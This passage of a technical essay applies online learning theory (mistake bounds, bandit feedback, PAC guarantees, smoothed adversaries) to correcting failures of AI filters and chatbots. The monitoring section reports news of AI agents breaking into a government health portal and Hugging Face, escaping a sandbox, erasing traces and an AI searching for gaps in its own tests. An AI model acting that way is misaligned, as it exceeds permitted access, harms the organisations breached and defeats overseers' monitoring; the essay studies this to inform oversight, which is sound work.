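| $10^6$ | 0.1% | 125 | 2,000 |
| $10^8$ | 0.01% | 1,250 | 20,000 |

A hundred times as many requests means ten times as many mistakes. The error rate falls from at most 2% to at most 0.2%, but the developer can't name a number of corrections after which the mistakes stop.

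The learner can do this without randomness. For the one-prompt rules, it can allow each prompt the first $\sqrt{T}$ times it appears and then block it once to check, which gives nearly the same bound. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a deterministic method exists for every class learnable with full feedback.

If no rule is fully right, learning is still possible with hidden answers, but the regret is higher. For a finite class, Raman and colleagues bound the expected regret by $3\sqrt{T\ln|H|}$. For the filter, this bound is about 7,900 over a million requests, compared with 1,860 when every answer is revealed.

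### Choosing the order

A developer who tests a filter on a stored batch of requests can choose which to try first. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that receives all $n$ requests in advance and picks the next one after each decision, but still sees the right answer only for requests it blocks.

A learner that can choose the order of requests makes only one mistake on a real-valued risk score. It starts with the highest score and works downwards, blocking each request until a wrong block shows that it should allow everything with a lower score. If an adversary chose the order, the mistakes would grow in proportion to $n$.

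Devale and colleagues found four possible rates for realizable problems. The number of mistakes grows in proportion to $n$ only if the VC dimension is infinite. If it is finite, the rate depends on the *star number*, the size of the largest set of requests such that one rule allows all of them and, for each request in the set, another rule blocks that request and allows the rest. Mistakes grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ if the star number is infinite, and at most as fast as $\log n$ if it is finite. In the finite case, they stay constant if a learner that received full feedback and chose the order of requests would also make a bounded number of mistakes.

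The star number is 1 for the risk score but infinite for the one-prompt rules over infinitely many prompts. Choosing the order of prompts doesn't help much with the one-prompt rules, because each suspicious prompt still needs its own test. The results also don't apply to live traffic, where users decide which prompt arrives next.

### Learning only that an answer was wrong

A user who says "wrong" or gives a thumbs-down reveals the right answer only when there are two possible answers. When there are more, the user rules out one answer without revealing the right one. The literature calls this *bandit feedback*. *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) describes a learner that proposes an answer and observes only whether it is correct.

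If a learner is told only that its answer is wrong, it may make 999 mistakes on a single prompt with 1,000 possible answers, any of which could be right. If it were told the right answer, it would make at most one. For a larger class of rules, the learner can give the answer that the most surviving rules support. With $k$ possible answers, at least $1/k$ of the surviving rules support that answer, so each "wrong" eliminates at least that share. With a million rules and 1,000 possible answers, the learner makes at most about 13,800 mistakes, compared with 19 if each correction included the right answer.

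For any class with $k$ labels, bandit feedback multiplies the best deterministic mistake bound by at most about $k\log k$. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) traces this result to Auer and Long in 1999 and reports that later work found classes that nearly reach this factor. For $k=1{,}000$, using the natural logarithm, the factor is about 6,900, so a bound of ten mistakes could become about 69,000. For $k=2$, the true factor is 1 rather than the 1.4 given by the formula, because learning that one label is wrong reveals the correct one.

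Bandit feedback does less harm when no rule is fully right. According to *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026), Daniely and Helbertal showed in 2013 that in this case it raises the regret by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ possible answers, or about 32 for 1,000 answers.

A chatbot can give far more than 1,000 replies to a prompt, so these bounds are useless if every reply counts as a separate answer. The developer can reduce $k$ by having the system learn a simpler choice, such as whether to refuse, answer in part or answer in full. With three options, the factor is about 3.3. Asking the user or a reviewer for the right answer removes the factor.

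### What share of failures anyone sees

Bandit feedback still reveals every mistake to the learner. Suppose instead that somebody reports each mistake with probability $r$, independently of the others, and that each report includes the right answer. The staff change the system only after a report. If the learner makes at most $M$ mistakes with full feedback, it now makes at most $M/r$ on average. For $M = 10$ and a reporting rate of 1%, this bound is 1,000 mistakes.

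This bound fails if $r$ is zero for some kind of failure. People who enjoy a flattering answer may never report it, and an attacker who has received dangerous instructions will not report them. The average reporting rate can still be high while mistakes of that kind continue without limit.

To estimate $r$, the developer needs a count of failures that doesn't depend on reports. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen replies and find 30 failures. A million replies then contain about 3,000 failures. If users reported 60 of those, the reporting rate is about 2%.

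Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show that even serious failures can go unnoticed for a long time. On June 18, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

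- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after looking back over billions of agent runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency keeps for security tips from the public.
- Almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of that inbox.

About eight weeks passed before OpenAI documented the failure, and another four before it told the agency. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing training incidents after its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Without that hack, the review might have come later or not at all.

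The government's systems didn't detect the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI also learned of the Hugging Face breach late, a week after it happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on June 27 about agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. For a mistake bound, a failure that someone sees but doesn't act on counts the same as an unseen one, because the learner doesn't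 change in either case.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In a separate incident in September, the alert took less than 15 minutes. These times are encouraging, but they come from incidents OpenAI knows about, so they can't be used to calculate the share of failures the monitoring misses.

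### What random review buys and costs

Reviewing a random sample gives every kind of failure some chance of detection, even those that no user would report. Suppose reviewers read a random share $q$ of the requests that the filter allowed, after the fact. Unlike a mentor whom the learner asks before acting, they can't prevent the mistake they find, but they also don't have to block a harmless request to learn the right answer. The expected number of wrongly allowed requests is at most $M/q$, and the reviewers read about $qT$ requests. For a learner with a mistake bound of ten and 100 million allowed requests:

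| Share reviewed | Requests to read | Limit on expected wrongly allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If one wrongly allowed request counts as much as $c$ reviews, the total in this table is lowest when $q=\sqrt{cM/T}$. With $c=100$, the developer should review about 0.32% of requests, which means 316,000 reviews and at most about 3,200 failures. Reviewers can skip any request on which all surviving rules agree, since the target is one of those rules. That saves a lot of work with a small class but very little with a large neural network, which could usually fit every correction so far and still answer a new prompt either way.

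Random review, like random testing, is poor at finding rare failures. If one request in a million leads to a disaster, 100 million requests will produce about 100 disasters, and reviewing a random 0.1% of the requests has about a 90% chance of missing them all.

The reviewers must also be able to recognize a failure from the record. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP (*OpenAI cảnh báo đến hơn 100 tổ chức*) cites a report by the security firm Asymmetric Security that OpenAI's agents tried to erase traces of their activity after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. If such attempts succeed, reviewers may pass a run they would otherwise have flagged.

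To find a one-off failure, a developer may have to search every run. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's look-back costs more than US\$500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 GPUs to process 50 petabytes of data. SGGP reports that OpenAI expects the review to take months, and a hundred days at that rate would cost more than \$50 million. OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations, although a notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent compromised their systems. A random 1% sample of the same runs would presumably cost far less, but it would have had a 99% chance of missing the run that broke into the Medicare portal.

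## Telling a guarantee for typical inputs from one against an opponent

Random review can miss a single serious failure and still give a good estimate of how often a system fails. Learning theory's *PAC guarantee*, short for "probably approximately correct", is statistical in the same way. A learner receives random instances with their right answers and outputs a rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that rule's error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ on new instances from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of request is as likely to arrive as it was when the sample was drawn.

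For a finite class that contains the target, Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives the standard number of examples that is enough:

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are fewer than $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. With the filter's 1,024 lists, 993 examples are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

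The formula holds for *any* learner whose rule fits the whole sample. Against an adversary, such a learner could need 1,023 corrections. Ordinary retraining therefore has a much better guarantee on typical inputs than against an opponent. Even the guarantee on typical inputs isn't useful for a network with a trillion 16-bit parameters, because it would require about $10^{15}$ labelled prompts, or 3,000 years' worth at a billion a day.

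| | PAC guarantee | Mistake bound |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | the error rate of the finished rule | the total number of mistakes |
| Inputs it covers | independent draws from one distribution | any sequence, including a hostile one |
| Chance that it fails | up to $\delta$ | none |
| When it lapses | the mix of inputs changes, or someone picks them | the target leaves the class, or corrections are wrong |

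A PAC guarantee can stop holding even if the system doesn't change. Suppose a filter errs on every request written in a certain slang, and such requests make up 0.1% of traffic. If they grow to 10% of traffic, the error rate from this fault alone rises to 10%.

### From a mistake bound to a PAC guarantee

A learner with a mistake bound must also do well on random requests. The chance that its current version errs on the next request is that version's error rate. The sum of these chances over $T$ requests is the expected number of mistakes, which can't exceed the bound $M$. With a bound of ten and 10,000 requests, the versions in use have an average error rate of at most 0.1%.

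The latest version may be worse than that average. Littlestone (1989), in *From On-Line to Batch Learning*, dealt with this by collecting every hypothesis the learner used, testing them afterwards and keeping the best. Gretta and Price, in *An Improved Online Reduction from PAC Learning to Mistake-Bounded Learning*, give the number of examples this takes as a constant times $(M + \ln\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon$.

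They also analyse a simpler method that doesn't store old versions. The learner changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, and stops as soon as one version gets

$$k = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}$$

random instances right in a row. A version with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ survives that long with probability at most $\delta/M$. At most $M$ versions can be wrong, so the chance of stopping on a bad one is at most $\delta$. For the filter, with an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, $k$ is 530, and eleven versions use at most 5,830 examples. The usual total is lower, because bad versions tend to fail early. Gretta and Price show that a constant times $M/\varepsilon$ is enough, unless the developer demands extremely high confidence.

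A guarantee for typical inputs does not imply one against an opponent. Real-valued cut-offs, for example, have no finite mistake bound, but a filter can still learn them from random requests. Suppose the filter blocks every score at or above the lowest one that a reviewer has said to block. It errs only on scores between the true cut-off and that lowest score. Its error rate is below 1% if at least one sampled request falls in the 1% of traffic just above the true cut-off, and 299 random requests make this 95% likely.

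If the filter keeps learning in this way, request number $t$ causes a mistake only if its score is the lowest so far among those that should be blocked. If the requests arrive in random order, the chance of this is at most $1/t$. Over a million requests, the filter therefore makes at most about 14 mistakes on average, whereas an opponent who chooses the scores can force a million.

Random choice makes a similar difference in the query game. With the 1,024 rules that each block one prompt, a hostile checker can reject 1,023 proposals from a proper learner. But a wrong proposal and the target disagree on only two prompts, so a checker that picks between them at random reveals the target half the time. Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, proved that a proper learner can learn any finite class $H$ with an expected $\log_2|H|$ queries at most, or ten for 1,024 rules,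 if the checker draws its counterexamples at random from a known distribution.

### Testing a finished version

Testing one finished rule takes far fewer examples than a guarantee for a whole class. If the rule's error rate is $\varepsilon$ or more, it gets $n$ random inputs right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this at 5% for an error rate of 0.1%, the developer needs

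$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{0.001} \approx 3{,}000.$$

If a rule fixed in advance passes 3,000 random inputs without error, its error rate is under 0.1% with 95% confidence. This holds whatever the size of the class, so the same 3,000 inputs would be enough to test the filter or a model with a trillion parameters. The test is therefore a practical substitute for a perfect checker, provided that someone can tell whether each answer is right.

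The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a particular rule is good. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 rules, of which ten are perfect and 990 have an error rate of exactly 0.1%. About 49 of the faulty rules pass along with the ten perfect ones, so more than 80% of the rules that pass are faulty.

The requirement that the system be fixed in advance matters just as much. If the staff repair the failures a test uncovers and then rerun it, the new version may pass only because the repairs cover those particular inputs. Each version needs fresh inputs, and even then, as with hidden tests, the risk that some faulty version passes grows with every attempt.

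Angluin solved this by making the test harder for each successive version. The $i$-th version may pass wrongly with probability at most $\delta/2^i$, and these chances add up to no more than $\delta$ however many versions follow. The number of random inputs for the $i$-th test is then

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta + i\ln 2\right).$$

Yarullin and Obiedkov (2020), in *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning*, point out that the permitted risk doesn't have to shrink so fast. They allow $\delta/(i(i+1))$ for the $i$-th version, which also adds up to $\delta$, and the tests then grow only with the logarithm of $i$. For an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence over the whole series:

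| Version | Inputs, Angluin | Inputs, Yarullin and Obiedkov |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 10th | 9,900 | 7,700 |
| 100th | 72,300 | 12,200 |
| 1,000th | 696,000 | 16,800 |

A developer with a mistake bound can do better still, because they know the maximum number of wrong versions in advance. For the filter, the maximum is ten, so every version can take the same test of about 5,300 inputs. *More Efficient Conversion of Equivalence-Query Algorithms to PAC Algorithms* (Gavaldà, 2008) reduced the average number of inputs per query for long series to little more than $1/\varepsilon$, which is 1,000 here.

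### What 0.1% means to an attacker

An error rate is an average over ordinary traffic. A filter with an error rate of 0.1% that handles a million requests a day makes about 1,000 mistakes daily, and an attacker needs only one of them. Even someone who sends random requests will find a failure after about 1,000 attempts on average, and can then send the same request again. The filter then fails every time for that attacker, although its error rate on ordinary traffic has hardly changed.

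Attackers also tend to use requests that ordinary users rarely send. A filter that fails only on an attack making up 0.01% of traffic passes the 3,000-input test 74% of the time. If the attack never occurs in the traffic being sampled, no number of random inputs can expose it.

Gourdeau proves a general version of this for an opponent who may change one yes-or-no feature of an input. A rule fails if it gets either the original or the changed input wrong. Only trivial classes of rules are learnable in this sense for every distribution. For example, suppose all the requests sampled for the filter are plain ones that set off no detector. Every list allows them, so every list has an error rate of zero, and the learner can't tell from the sample which detectors belong on the target's list. The opponent then adds one kind of content to a plain request, which sets off one detector. The PAC guarantee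 doesn't cover this request, but the mistake bound of ten still holds as long as somebody reports the failures.

That distribution is extreme, but the problem remains with a more even one. Gourdeau shows that, for rules equivalent to the filter's lists, the number of examples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of features the opponent can change, even if all inputs are equally likely.

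More random examples are therefore a poor defence. Gourdeau also studies a checker that searches the neighbourhood of each training example for counterexamples. If the checker can make every change the opponent can, robust learning becomes possible for any distribution, and mistake bounds limit the number of searches. If it searches a smaller neighbourhood, robust learning is again impossible for a wide variety of classes. Developers' testers who look for attacks therefore need at least as much freedom to alter a prompt as the attackers will have.

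### Waiting for the last failure

Even without an opponent, the last failures can take a long time to turn up. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an ICML position paper, models this as a *coupon-collector* problem, in which a collector buys packets at random until the set is complete. A newly deployed model fails in $M$ scenarios. In each round, users run into one of the $M$ at random. If the model still fails there, staff try to repair that scenario and succeed with probability $p$.

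When $u$ scenarios are left, a round repairs one of them with probability $pu/M$, so the average wait is $M/(pu)$ rounds. Adding up the waits from $u=M$ down to $u=1$ gives an expected total of

$$\frac{M}{p}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1M\right).$$

The sum in brackets is the $M$th *harmonic number*, about 7.49 for $M=1{,}000$. With $p=0.8$, the staff need about 9,360 rounds. The first 500 repairs take about 870 of these, and the last ten take about 3,660. The random test can also miss the last failure. When one scenario in 1,000 still fails, the error rate is 0.1%, so a 3,000-input test misses the failure 5% of the time.

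Chang and colleagues compare this with repairing a whole group of scenarios that share a cause. With $K$ groups of equal size, $K$ replaces $M$ in the formula. They assume group repairs succeed less often. The table uses 50 groups of 20 scenarios and a success rate of 40%.

| | One at a time | By shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds until nothing fails | 9,360 | 560 |
| Expected repair attempts | 1,250 | 125 |
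| Peak of the expected backlog of known, unrepaired failures | 82 | 27 |

With these numbers, repair by cause needs fewer rounds if it succeeds at least 2.4% of the time. A smaller hypothesis class gives the same advantage. If the scenarios form 50 groups whose members pass or fail together, an adversary can force only 50 corrections instead of 1,000.

However, counting rounds overstates the work. Chang and colleagues treat every round as a cycle of analysis, retraining and release, but most of the 9,360 rounds need no repair because the user meets a scenario that the model already handles. The advantage of grouping is tenfold when measured in repair attempts, compared with nearly seventeenfold when measured in rounds.

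How long the process takes also depends on who chooses the scenarios. An opponent who triggers an unrepaired failure in every round would end it after about 1,250 rounds, much sooner than random users would, but one who never triggers the last failure can keep it from ending. If every repair succeeds, the mistake bound is 1,000 regardless of who chooses.

Chang and colleagues chose assumptions that favour patching one failure at a time, and say that their figures are optimistic for both methods. They assume that the list of failures is finite and fixed, although they doubt that this is true of systems in open-ended use. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, neither process ends. They also assume that repairs never undo earlier ones and that all scenarios are equally common, which is the quickest case for a collector. If just one of the 1,000 scenarios came up once in a million rounds, the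 staff would wait 1.25 million rounds on average to repair it. Unequal frequencies may make repair by cause more attractive, because a common failure can lead the staff to a rare one with the same cause.

The comparison depends most on the assumption that the staff know the groups. Chang and colleagues give the example of a car that hit a parked fire engine in 2023 with its driver-assistance system on, and a similar failure at a parked school bus in 2025. They argue that a repair aimed at "public service vehicles stopped in traffic" would have covered both. This grouping is obvious now but may not have been in 2023. Their only evidence that the developer had patched the fire-engine case is that nobody reported another such crash. They list finding the causes behind a set of failures as an open problem. They also accept that patching failures one at a time may be good enough if they are few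 and easy to list, or have little in common.

Small errors in the grouping can remove most of the time saved. Suppose each repair by cause fixes only 18 of the 20 scenarios in its group. The 50 groups still take about 560 rounds, but 100 scattered failures remain. Repairing those one at a time takes another 6,480 rounds, for a total of about 7,000. Grouping still lowers the failure rate much faster. After 560 rounds the model fails in 10% of scenarios, compared with 64% with single repairs.

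## Limiting how freely the opponent can choose

For a real-valued cut-off, an opponent who picks the scores can force a mistake on each of a million requests, while a million scores in random order cause about 14 mistakes. Most real traffic lies between these extremes, because customers change their habits but don't place each request exactly where the filter is least certain. A developer may therefore get a useful guarantee by assuming that the opponent's choices are limited.

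### An opponent who can't aim precisely

A *smoothed* adversary picks a probability distribution for each request instead of the request itself. It can pick a new distribution every round, after seeing everything so far, but it can't make any set of requests more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed *base distribution*, such as last year's traffic. Here $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1. If $\sigma$ is 1, every request comes from the base distribution, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the restriction disappears. If $\sigma$ is 0.01, the adversary can raise one kind of request from 0.1% of traffic to 10%, but it can't send a kind that has zero probability under the base distribution.

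This restriction prevents the adversary from bisecting forever. Suppose the base distribution spreads scores evenly between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is 0.01. The filter always uses the midpoint of the range where the cut-off could still lie, so each mistake at least halves that range. After seven mistakes the range is narrower than 0.01, and the adversary can no longer put every score inside it. After 20 mistakes, a new score has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing inside it. Over a million requests the filter makes at most about 28 mistakes on average, and ten times as many requests add about three more. The total grows very slowly but has no upper limit. Even with uniformly random scores and a random cut-off, the best possible learner makes about seven mistakes in a million requests, and the number keeps rising with more requests.

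Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning: Stochastic and Constrained Adversaries*, argued that bisection gives a real-world opponent an unreasonable amount of precision. In their version, the adversary picks a score and random noise then shifts it slightly. If the noise covers a range of width $\gamma$, the regret over $T$ requests is at most

$$2 + \sqrt{2T\,(4\ln T + \ln(1/\gamma))}.$$

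For a million requests, the bound is about 10,900 with a width of 0.01 and only 12,900 with a width of a trillionth. It grows slightly faster than $\sqrt{T}$. The noise assumption suits measurements but not text, because a prompt reaches the chatbot exactly as its author typed it.

### From cut-offs to other classes

For a class of VC dimension $d$, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved a regret bound that Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, state in simplified form as a constant times

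$$\sqrt{d\,T\ln(T/\sigma)}.$$

With $d=10$, $\sigma=0.01$ and a million requests, this is about 13,600, ignoring the constant. The original formula is slightly tighter and gives 12,900. The regret again grows a little faster than $\sqrt{T}$. An adversary that can concentrate its requests a hundred times more tightly raises the figure only to 15,200.

The learner first replaces the class with a finite list, chosen so that every rule in the class has a stand-in that disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the base distribution. The list needs at most $(41/\varepsilon)^d$ rules. The learner then runs a randomized weighted vote over the list. The adversary can make disagreements at most $1/\sigma$ times as common as they are under the base distribution, so with $\varepsilon = \sigma/T$, each rule disagrees with its stand-in at most once on average over the $T$ rounds.

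An adaptive adversary could still steer later requests towards whichever stand-ins are doing badly. Haghtalab and colleagues rule this out by comparing its requests with a much larger random collection. For each of the million requests, they would draw 2,000 independent requests from the base distribution. They can link these draws to the adversary's so that, with probability at least 99.8%, the collection of two billion contains all of the adversary's requests. Adding requests can't reduce the number of disagreements, so a limit on disagreements in the random collection also applies to the adversary's requests.

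If one rule, fixed in advance, is right on every request, the same list gives a much lower total. The rule's stand-in errs about once on average, so the bound for weighted majority gives

$$2.41\left(1 + d\log_2\frac{41\,T}{\sigma}\right),$$

or about 770 mistakes for the numbers above. Ten times as many requests add about 80. For linear rules, *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (2022) also obtains a total that grows only logarithmically in the realizable case.

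All these learners know the base distribution. Uncertainty among several known candidates adds little. According to *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (2023), $K$ candidates change $\ln(T/\sigma)$ to $\ln(KT/\sigma)$, so a thousand candidates raise the 13,600 figure to 15,900. Not knowing the base distribution at all is far worse. *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) shows that for some class of VC dimension 10, a smoothed adversary can then force about 2,600 mistakes in a million requests, even if one rule is perfect. The number of mistakes grows as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of logarithmically.

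Blanchard also gives a method that works without knowing the base distribution or $\sigma$, and its regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible. Those factors are large in practice. Even if the unknown constant is 1, the bound exceeds 22 million for the million requests, and it stays above the number of requests until there are about six billion of them.

Montasser and colleagues leave the opponent unrestricted and relax the comparison instead. They count the best rule as wrong on a request if it errs anywhere within a distance $\gamma$ of that request. For a cut-off between 0 and 1 with $\gamma = 0.01$, the learner makes at most about 2,200 more mistakes over a million requests than the best rule does under this stricter count. The bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of requests, and is useful only if few requests fall near the cut-off.

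### Counterexamples that don't favour either rule

Braverman and colleagues treat each deployment of a model as a query and limit how the environment in the query game picks its counterexamples. The learner must be proper, and the environment may accept a proposal that is merely good enough.

Let $CE(h,c)$ be the distribution of counterexamples when the proposal is $h$ and the target is $c$. The generator is *symmetric* if, after any history of proposals,

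$$CE(h,c) = CE(c,h).$$

The opponent's choice is symmetric if it depends on which two rules disagree, but not on which of them is the target. Picking at random among the disagreements is symmetric. So is going through a fixed list of requests, perhaps from simple to complex, and returning the first on which the rules differ.

The hostile checker for the 1,024 one-prompt rules isn't symmetric, because it always returns the prompt that the proposal blocks. If the proposal blocks prompt 17 and the target blocks prompt 900, it returns 17, and if the two rules are swapped, it returns 900. A checker that picks one of the two prompts at random is symmetric. It reveals the target half the time, so the learner needs at most two counterexamples on average, and the chance that it needs more than ten is below 1 in 1,000.

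For any finite class, the proof uses the Littlestone dimension to measure progress:

1. Suppose the surviving rules have dimension $d$, and the counterexample is $x$. As in the proof for the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the rules that agree with the proposal on $x$ and those that agree with the target on $x$ can't both have dimension $d$.
2. Call a round wasted if the target's group still has dimension $d$. For a given $x$, swapping proposal and target can't leave the round wasted both times. Since the generator picks $x$ in the same way after the swap, the chances of a wasted round before and after it add up to at most 1.
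3. If the opponent drew the target from some lottery over the surviving rules, the learner could draw its proposal from the same lottery. By symmetry, the chance of a wasted round would be at most 1/2.
4. The learner doesn't know the opponent's lottery. But von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game, if the learner has a good reply to every lottery, it also has one lottery that is good against every target.

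So in each round the dimension falls with probability at least 1/2. If $E(d)$ is the expected number of queries from dimension $d$, then

$$E(d) \le 1 + \tfrac12 E(d) + \tfrac12 E(d-1),$$

which gives $E(d) \le E(d-1) + 2$. With one rule left, a single query is enough, so $E(d) \le 2d+1$. This total is finite and doesn't grow with time, though it limits an average and not every run.

No learner can do much better in general. Braverman and colleagues construct a symmetric checker that follows the proposal and the target down a complete mistake tree and returns the request where they first differ. With a random target, each counterexample takes the learner at most two levels down on average, so a tree of depth ten takes at least five counterexamples on average.

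For the ten detectors, the upper bound is 21 queries on average, which is worse than the 11 that striking off detectors guarantees against any checker. Symmetry mainly helps with classes like the one-prompt rules, where learning is slow because the learner must be proper.

The learner also has to know how the generator works. Suppose the checker goes through the prompts from 1 to 1,024. A learner who knows this proposes "block prompt 1,024" first, and if that is wrong, the checker returns the prompt that the target blocks. A learner who believes that the checker starts from 1,024 would propose "block prompt 1", then 2, then 3, and get 1,023 useless counterexamples if the target blocks prompt 1,024. Braverman and colleagues suggest giving the learner samples from the generator's distribution instead of full knowledge, but leave open how efficiently a learner could work this way.

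### Infinite classes and missing answers

The guarantee fails for the one-prompt rules if there are infinitely many prompts, although their Littlestone dimension is still 1. Suppose the checker draws prompt $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ until it finds a disagreement. If the learner proposes prompt 1 and the target is prompt 21, the checker has about a one in a million chance of returning prompt 21. For any finite series of proposals the learner plans, the opponent can pick a target so rare that the checker almost certainly returns the proposed prompt every time. The learner may eventually find any given target, but no single limit on the expected number of queries holds for all targets.

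With only 1,024 prompts, the learner can start with the rarest one. If the target is any other prompt, it is at least twice as common, so the checker reveals it with probability at least two thirds. An infinite class has no rarest prompt, so the minimax step in the proof fails.

Symmetry also doesn't make up for not being told the right answer. If users only flag a response as wrong and there are $k$ possible answers, Braverman and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $d\,k\ln k$ on the expected number of queries, so bandit feedback increases the number of queries needed by the same order as in the prediction game. The bound is finite for a finite class, and some classes need that many queries. Their learner tracks every possible set of right answers to the flagged prompts and gives more weight to the sets that contradict its failed proposals.

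### Knowing the requests in advance

A developer working through a stored backlog knows every request before the first correction, but not the right answers. Learning theorists call this *transductive* online learning. If the backlog holds a million scores, a cut-off can divide them in at most 1,000,001 ways. The halving algorithm therefore makes at most 19 mistakes instead of a million, even if an opponent chose the scores and their order.

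Hanneke, Moran and Shafer (2023), in *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning*, proved that the worst-case number of mistakes on $n$ requests must equal $n$, grow as $\log n$, or stay constant. Growth is logarithmic for real-valued cut-offs and for linear rules with several inputs, according to *Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024). Classes with finite Littlestone dimension have a constant limit, as they do without the list. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning*, study a related setting with unlimited possible answers, where every learnable class also has either a bounded or a logarithmic number of mistakes.

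Knowing the prompts in advance can also lower a mistake bound that is already finite. Chase, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) showed in *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning* that the opponent can still force on the order of $\sqrt{L}$ mistakes for every class of Littlestone dimension $L$, and that for some classes it can force no more than that. If $L$ for a trillion-parameter network were as high as its $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits allow, the opponent could force about four million mistakes, up to a constant factor, even if the learner knew every prompt in advance.

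For live traffic, the developer would have to forecast the requests. Raman, Xie and Zhou (2025), in *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression*, analyse such forecasts for learners that predict numbers. If the forecast is wrong 1,000 times in a million requests, the main part of their bound is the sum of the bounds for 1,000 separate lists of 1,000 requests each. The bound still grows over time, but a bad forecast never makes it worse than it would be with no forecast.

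### Which description fits real use

The table compares the limits for dimension 10, with $\sigma = 0.01$ where it applies. "Dimension" means the Littlestone dimension in the last row and the VC dimension in the others.

| Assumption | What the figure is | A million requests | A billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed opponent, known base, no perfect rule | limit on regret, without the constant | 13,600 | 503,000 |
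| Smoothed opponent, known base, perfect rule | limit on expected mistakes | 770 | 1,010 |
| Smoothed opponent, unknown base, perfect rule | mistakes an opponent can force | 2,600 | 82,900 |
| Requests known in advance, perfect rule | limit on mistakes | 177 | 277 |
| Symmetric counterexamples, finite class | limit on expected queries | 21 | 21 |

Ordinary users fit the smoothed description fairly well, because they choose requests for their own purposes. The developer can check past traffic for the largest jump in any one kind of request, though a new product or news event can produce requests that the old traffic never contained. Even so, if users report wrongly blocked requests and not wrongly allowed ones, the counterexamples aren't symmetric. With the one-prompt rules, even well-meaning users would then report only the prompt that the current filter blocks, just as the hostile checker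 does.

Paid testers can come closer to symmetry because the developer decides what they report. A test suite that runs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure is symmetric by construction, and the developer knows the order. The loop then ends when a version passes the suite, but passing doesn't show that the version is right on other inputs. Testers are also roughly symmetric if they sample real requests at random and report both needless refusals and harmful answers, but not if they are told to find only harmful answers.

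Attackers who optimize against the current model don't fit the symmetric description. They look for requests that the model allows and the target forbids, so their choice of requests depends on which rule is deployed, and they have no reason to report what they find. The same is true of an AI system that searches for gaps in its own tests, as METR observed with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The smoothed bound can technically cover an attacker who sends one exact prompt, because the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens, so an unrestricted opponent is a smoothed one with $\sigma = 10^{-500}$ and a uniform base distribution. For $d=10$, the regret bound over a million requests rises from 13,600 to about 108,000, which is a poor guarantee against an attacker who needs only one success.

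For a large network, the VC dimension matters more than $\sigma$. If the VC dimension is a billion, the bound exceeds the number of requests until far past the first million, even for a mildly restricted opponent ($\sigma=0.01$). Bringing the regret down to 1% of requests would take about a thousand years at a billion labelled prompts a day.

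## Checking what one training update does to earlier corrections

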